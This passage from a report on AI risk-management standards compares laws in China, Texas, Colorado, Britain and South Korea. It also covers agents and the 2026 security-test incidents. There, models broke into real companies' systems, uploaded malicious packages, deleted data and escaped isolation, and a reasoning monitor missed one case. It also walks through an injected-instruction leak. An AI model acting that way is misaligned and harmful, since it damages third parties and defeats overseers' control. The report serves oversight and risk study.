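Before collecting data from a website or other source, the provider must also check a sample, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The test of the model's answers uses raw output, so a provider cannot pass by adding a filter that deletes bad answers.

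The two limits on refusals work well together, because without the second, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, and on gender and health.

The 90% pass mark is weaker because it applies to the average over all the risks. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights. Those 140 questions make up 7% of the bank, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 70 of them. A chatbot that answers all 70 badly and everything else well scores 93% and passes, although it defames people and reveals private information whenever it is prompted to.

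A separate limit for each risk would prevent this but would need more questions. If a chatbot answers 20 questions on one risk without a fault, this only rules out failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The minimum numbers of questions also reflect the government's priorities. There must be at least 50 questions on harming the national image and at least 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health.

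### How the Chinese list gets its force

The "T" in GB/T means that a Chinese standard is recommended, not mandatory. But according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, such a standard becomes mandatory in practice once a regulator refers to it in its enforcement measures. The regulator here is the Cyberspace Administration of China, where providers file their services.

The standard is based on a 2024 technical document, available in English as ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Providers had to assess their service against that document's requirements and submit the report when they filed. The new standard also supports filing and registration, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that meets the pass marks therefore has a better chance of bringing its service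 to market.

The Chinese standard lists 31 risks in an appendix marked "for reference", much like the example hazards in Europe's draft risk management standard. But the Chinese standard's main text uses those risks to define the 90% pass mark, so a provider cannot ignore them.

The document's preface lists about 40 organisations that helped to write it, among them Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It also names the main drafters, but not their employers. CEN-CENELEC discloses less than this about its AI committee.

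How strictly the authorities apply the standard is uncertain. CSET's introduction to its English translation doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release models. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

### Texas: a narrow defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids certain intentional acts, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but it has no hazard list. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The penalty for an uncorrected violation is $10,000 to $12,000 if a court considers it curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not.

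The law firm DLA Piper (2025) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2026. It describes a safe harbour under which a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, or if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework.

The act itself protects a company that follows a framework only if the company also discovers the violation through its own internal review. If the attorney general finds the violation first, complying with the NIST profile is not enough under this provision. The provision does not, however, require the company to have corrected the violation it found.

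The defence would make little difference to the hiring tool. If the tool gives women lower scores by accident, its provider has not broken this act, because unequal results are not enough to prove intent. An employer that discriminates on purpose is unlikely to expose itself in an internal review. The defence is more useful to a large company whose head office discovers a violation by one department. If the lender is a federally insured bank, it needs the defence even less, because the act treats such banks as complying with its discrimination rule if they follow banking law.

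The act refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so when NIST revises the profile, it changes what Texas companies must do to qualify, without a vote in Texas. The profile only suggests actions, so a court would have to decide how many of them amount to substantial compliance. The act also accepts other "nationally or internationally recognized" frameworks, which could include ISO/IEC 42001, but it names no authority to decide which ones count, whereas in the EU the Commission decides.

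### Colorado: a defence that disappeared

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave companies a stronger reason to follow a framework. Companies that used high-risk AI had to take reasonable care, and they could show this by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). An employer with a biased hiring tool could have cited its programme as evidence of reasonable care, even if the employer had not found the bias itself.

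Colorado repealed its AI Act before the act took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs and loans. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights.

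Colorado's new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Under the old law, companies could base the programme on either NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 (LawFuel). Companies may still find these documents useful, but the new law offers no defence for following them. Applicants will get more information about automated decisions, but the law no longer requires anyone to look for the hazards that lead to bad ones.

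Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that xAI challenged the 2024 law as unconstitutional and that the federal government joined the case. The state's attorney general must also issue rules explaining what "materially influence" means by the same date, so companies may have little time to adapt.

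### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress could override state AI laws broadly.

A bipartisan House draft would block certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes these as laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Colorado's new law could survive because it regulates how companies use AI in decisions. The Texas act is at greater risk of being blocked because it covers development as well as use.

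A Senate draft appears to go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Until Congress decides, a company that adopts a framework only for the legal protection risks not getting it.

### Britain: safety cases without an AI law

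Britain has no general AI law, and regulators apply existing law in their own sectors. The operator of a nuclear site must produce safety cases as a condition of its licence, and offshore oil and gas installations need them too. If AI is part of the safety argument, the operator has to justify its use in the safety case, and Adelard's framework for the nuclear regulator can help with that.

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a neural network inspects pictures of welds in a nuclear plant and misses two cracks in every hundred. If a second inspection by a person would find most of these, the operator has to add it unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. This applies even if the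 network has an excellent test score.

This approach can address a new hazard before anyone lists it. But it depends heavily on the regulator's staff being skilled enough to spot a safety case that lacks substance, as the Nimrod's did. It also covers only some sectors. For example, an employer can use a hiring tool without a regulator first accepting a safety case for it. A rejected applicant can sue under equality law, but first has to suspect that the tool was unfair.

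### South Korea: duties before details

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration. Like the EU's Annex III, the act lists sensitive areas in which AI can count as "high-impact". These areas include student assessment, and the government can add others by decree, according to CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

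According to the summary in AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, operators of high-impact AI must have a risk management plan, explain the AI's decisions, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. They only have to "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

The law firm Baker Botts describes four layers of rules: the act, a decree, official notices and guidelines. The notices specify what companies must document and how they should manage risks. The guidelines contain the practical methods and checklists, but they are not binding.

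Kim Si-so (2026) reports in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* that employers consider the transparency criteria under South Korea's AI Basic Act unclear and that the notice on high-impact AI is not final. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won for breaches such as failing to tell people in advance about high-impact or generative AI. The government suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, with the grace period ending in January 2027. The Korea Enterprises Federation has asked for an extension, arguing that companies may have to rebuild their systems if the rules change. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented in January, only 2% had a compliance plan and were preparing.

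It is also uncertain whom the act covers. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), Kim Dong-won reports on a talk in which the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a lender that builds its own model to screen loan applications. Because the lender provides its customers with loans, not AI, it could argue that it is not an AI business under the act and need not tell applicants about the model. Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted lawmakers to rule it out. The EU AI Act largely avoids the problem because a company that puts its own system into service counts as a provider even if it does not sell the system.

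### What each design asks of a company

| Place | Who lists the hazards? | Is the list binding? | Pass mark? | What does a company gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The provider, with examples in a draft standard | No, but the duty to find hazards is | No | Presumption of conformity, once the EU cites the standard |
| China | A committee of state bodies, companies and universities | In practice, through filing | Yes | Easier entry to the market |
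| Texas | NIST or another framework's publisher | No | No | A defence for violations it finds itself |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Nobody | No list | No | No special defence |
| Britain, nuclear sites | The operator, in its safety case | No fixed list, but the safety case is | None specific to AI | Meets a condition of its licence |
| South Korea | The operator, with help from official guidelines | The guidelines are not; the duties are | None in the act | Lower risk of an order or a fine |

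China is the only one of these countries to set a general pass mark for AI. It can do this partly because its standard covers a single kind of product and because the state decides which content is unacceptable. The Chinese example therefore supports separate European limits for particular uses, such as recruitment, more than it supports a single limit for all high-risk AI.

A pass mark makes companies easier to compare, but it also encourages them to aim for the mark itself. A Chinese provider writes its own question bank and can choose easy questions, as long as it includes enough for each risk. A British nuclear operator has more freedom to choose what it measures but must persuade a specialist regulator that its evidence is good enough. A useful test of the hiring tool would set a fixed limit on unequal error rates and use job applications that the provider has neither written nor seen.

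## Do the lists and standards work for general-purpose models and agents?

China's pass marks apply to a chatbot's answers. The same model may also write software, read a company's e-mail or work on a task for hours with little supervision. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. An agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. The older hazard lists still cover many of the ordinary mistakes behind recent accidents with these systems, but they include very little about how a model reasons and acts during a long task.

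### What breaks without an intended purpose

The methods described so far start from a system's intended use. SMIRK's developers could restrict it to a straight country road in daylight, and the makers of the braking car could count 108 combinations of conditions and find one with too little data. But nobody can list all the requests, documents and websites that an office assistant will encounter if it reads e-mail, runs software and searches the web, so a tester has no fixed set of conditions to check the data against.

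Some hazards arise only when another company builds a product with the model. A firm that adds the model to exam-marking software knows how teachers use the marks but usually cannot inspect the training data. The model's developer has that data but may not know that the schools use its model.

Wisakanto and colleagues note that some of a model's capabilities may appear only in use. A hazard analysis can therefore go out of date even though the model has not changed, because a user has connected the model to a new tool or found a better way to instruct it.

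Tools also change what a tester has to measure. Raza and colleagues argue that agents should be assessed on their whole sequence of actions, including how they use tools and recover from errors. Suppose 99.9% of the assistant's actions are harmless and each task takes 500 actions. If errors are independent, only about 61% of its tasks (0.999⁵⁰⁰) contain no harmful action. Raza and colleagues also cap the oversight score of agents that wait for a person's confirmation less than 80% of the time. An agent that skipped one confirmation in six would avoid the cap, even if the one it skipped was for deleting a database.

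### A catalogue for general-purpose AI

Gipiškis and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab compiled a catalogue of risk sources (AI hazards) and measures against them. They placed the entries in the public domain so that standards writers can copy them directly. The catalogue covers, in order, model development, evaluation, attacks and failure modes, agents, deployment, cybersecurity and effects on society.

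The entries on data show how the scale of these models changes familiar hazards. Developers who collect text from much of the web can't have people check a good share of it, as the provider of a hiring tool can with job applications. Automatic filters that remove poisoned, false or toxic material may also discard a lot of useful data. Other risk sources include missing documentation when organisations share data, changes to data by people who don't know the subject, and poor quality control, which can let test questions leak into the training set and invalidate the test results.

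One of the measures for training is to restrict the model's access to the web. Another is to design the model so that retraining it for malicious purposes becomes too costly. This second measure is marked as experimental, meaning that researchers know little about its drawbacks.

The list of 24 AI hazards includes problems with synthetic data, whereas Gipiškis and colleagues list synthetic data as a measure, because it can add examples of a minority group or help protect privacy. Both classifications are correct, and Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can itself create risk, so a team that adopts one from their catalogue has to look for new hazards afterwards.

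The entries describe measures but not when to use them. This makes the catalogue easy to adapt to different laws, but a developer who reads about restricting web access still has to decide whether a particular model needs it. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend using the catalogue as a checklist and warn that it is not exhaustive.

They think the hardest step is arguably deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In mature fields, engineers can sometimes look up a limit in an approved standard, but no such limits exist for the newest models. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the AI Act, the developer should not make the moral part of this decision alone and should find out what society accepts. The draft European risk management standard raises the same problem for high-risk systems, but providers of those systems at least know who the applicants or patients are.

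### Open problems at every step

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the research on each step of risk management for frontier AI. They point out that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 mainly address narrow systems. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Step | Where the problems lie | Example with the office assistant |
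|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scope, objectives and criteria | The developer cannot name every use, so it cannot set a limit for each |
| Identification | Risk sources, events, controls and consequences | A user connects the assistant to a tool that nobody considered |
| Analysis | Gathering information; estimating severity and likelihood | Too few accidents have happened to estimate a rate |
| Evaluation | Accepting risks; deciding on deployment | The developer gains from a release, while other people bear much of the risk |
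| Mitigation | Measures for the data, model, system and wider ecosystem | Another company builds a product and leaves out a filter |

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three kinds, which need different remedies. Some reflect a lack of scientific consensus, for instance on how to measure whether a model will behave the same way in use as in a test, and require research. Others arise because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, for example if a company decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing its test results. Standards bodies could address these conflicts. The third kind are failures to do what experts already agree on, such as checking that a sealed test environment is sealed.

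By design, the paper offers no solutions. It also cautions that a step may have few listed problems because researchers have explored it less, so the number of problems doesn't show which step is weakest. Its 29 authors include Wisakanto and people who compiled the MIT database and the AI Standards Lab catalogue, so agreement among these works is weaker confirmation than their number suggests.

### Estimating risk in bands

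Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a way to do the analysis step in 2025. They adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and spaceflight to estimate how likely different chains of events are to end in an accident. An assessor would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Look for hazards with the taxonomy of the system's capabilities described earlier.
2. Trace the pathways from these hazards to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
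3. Estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and record the evidence and assumptions.
4. Reconcile the estimates with test results. A workbook then combines them into a "report card" for the people who decide.

The bands are a response to the lack of accident data. In this invented example, the office assistant leaks a private file because someone has hidden instructions in a document:

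| Link in the chain | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A task involves a document with hidden instructions | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The assistant follows them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| It sends a private file to an outsider | 1 in 10 | Every time |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If the assistant handles 10 million tasks a day, the estimate is between one and 1,000 leaks a day. The range is this wide because it combines three bands that each span a factor of ten. The estimate is still enough to show that the company must act, because even the low end is one leak a day. But it could not show whether the assistant met a limit of 50 leaks a day.

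Another difficulty is that the chain can change. Wisakanto and colleagues compare an AI system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, because it may fail in ways that are not in the assessor's diagram. The method still makes an assessor's assumptions visible, so a reviewer can challenge them.

### A code without a presumption

An exam-marking product built on a general-purpose model can be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and the standards for such systems then apply to it. Separate rules apply to the model itself. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk to society at large, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of computation. The provider's duties then include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

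A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. If one were requested in December 2026 and progressed at the pace of EN 18286, it would not be cited until 2030.

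The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, explains the code's commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report adds a detailed checklist for assigning the roles. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the commitment and the checklist concern the organisation, not the model.

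### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' computers during security tests, so the lists can be compared with what went wrong. Anthropic described its first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four cases occurred in exercises that the same outside partner had built. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

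- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when its reasoning reached the conclusion that they were real.
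- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The older lists have an entry for most of the organisational causes, at least in general terms:

| Cause | Closest entry on an older list |
|---|---|
| The test environment was connected to the internet | Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (24 AI hazards) |
| The instructions did not state which systems the model could attack | The same entry |
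| The model acted for hours without a person approving its steps | Inappropriate degree of automation (24 AI hazards) |
| An outside partner built the faulty environment | Value chain and component integration (NIST's generative AI profile) |
| Tests before release had not covered such a situation | Unrepresentative risk testing (IBM's Atlas) |
| The model's reasoning explained away evidence that the targets were real | No direct entry among the 24; misleading confidence is the closest |
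| The model kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm | No entry among the 24 |

Counting this as a match is generous, because hindsight makes it easy to connect a broad entry to a known accident. A team that read the entry "operational design domain" in January might have described the exercise carefully and still not tested the network connection. The AI Standards Lab's measure of restricting web access is more specific, but it applies to training, and these accidents happened during evaluation.

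Anthropic calls the last two causes "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. On this view, the old entries were good enough, but people failed to apply them. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Isolation cannot prevent that kind of accident, and an office assistant that searches the web needs internet access. For agents, the two missing entries therefore matter more than the configuration mistake.

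Anthropic itself overlooked them at first. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, changing the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. Making it clearer that they were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A hazard log closed in July would have recorded the open connection but not the model's behaviour.

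A specific entry can also greatly reduce the number of runs a tester needs to find a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a team that sampled such runs at random would need about 70,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a break-in. When Anthropic recreated the conditions, with a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two runs would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. The rate in the recreated test may not apply to the real internet, but the difference is so large that knowing which situation to set up clearly matters more than running many tests.

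Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in it about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

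### Safety cases at OpenAI

In an accident in July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

OpenAI's formal risk process may not have covered that model. The company's governance framework for the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and other standards. Its process for systemic risks applies to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally.

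Safety cases could fill this gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

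Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case applies to a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context once it is on the market, but it has one during training because it runs on the developer's own computers. A claim such as "no model in training can reach the internet" has clear limits, and engineers can test it without knowing everything the model can do. So a safety case for training is more realistic than one for every later use.

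OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends the approach from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour, on filters and on investigations of suspicious users.

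One incident has already tested the claim about internet access. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the service that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The monitoring worked after the isolation failed, but the human response caused most of the delay. OpenAI has since blocked this route in two independent layers. Its monitoring now stops the work automatically if it detects internet access, and a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

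### What outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report test results for its most advanced models, and accounts of incidents. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if there is disagreement, an internal advisory group decides. Outside organisations also test the most capable models before release. These publications and tests don't let a reader time the 35-second stop or inspect the barriers around the training computers.

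People with access to the company could do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside assessors, who are to examine the models' behaviour, the safeguards and the monitoring systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive.

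Anthropic has given METR wide-ranging access to investigate its four incidents, including transcripts from outside the incident periods. Anthropic employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can compare the model's actions with the company's explanation of them. Publishing the transcript is closer to what the SMIRK team did when it published its whole safety case.
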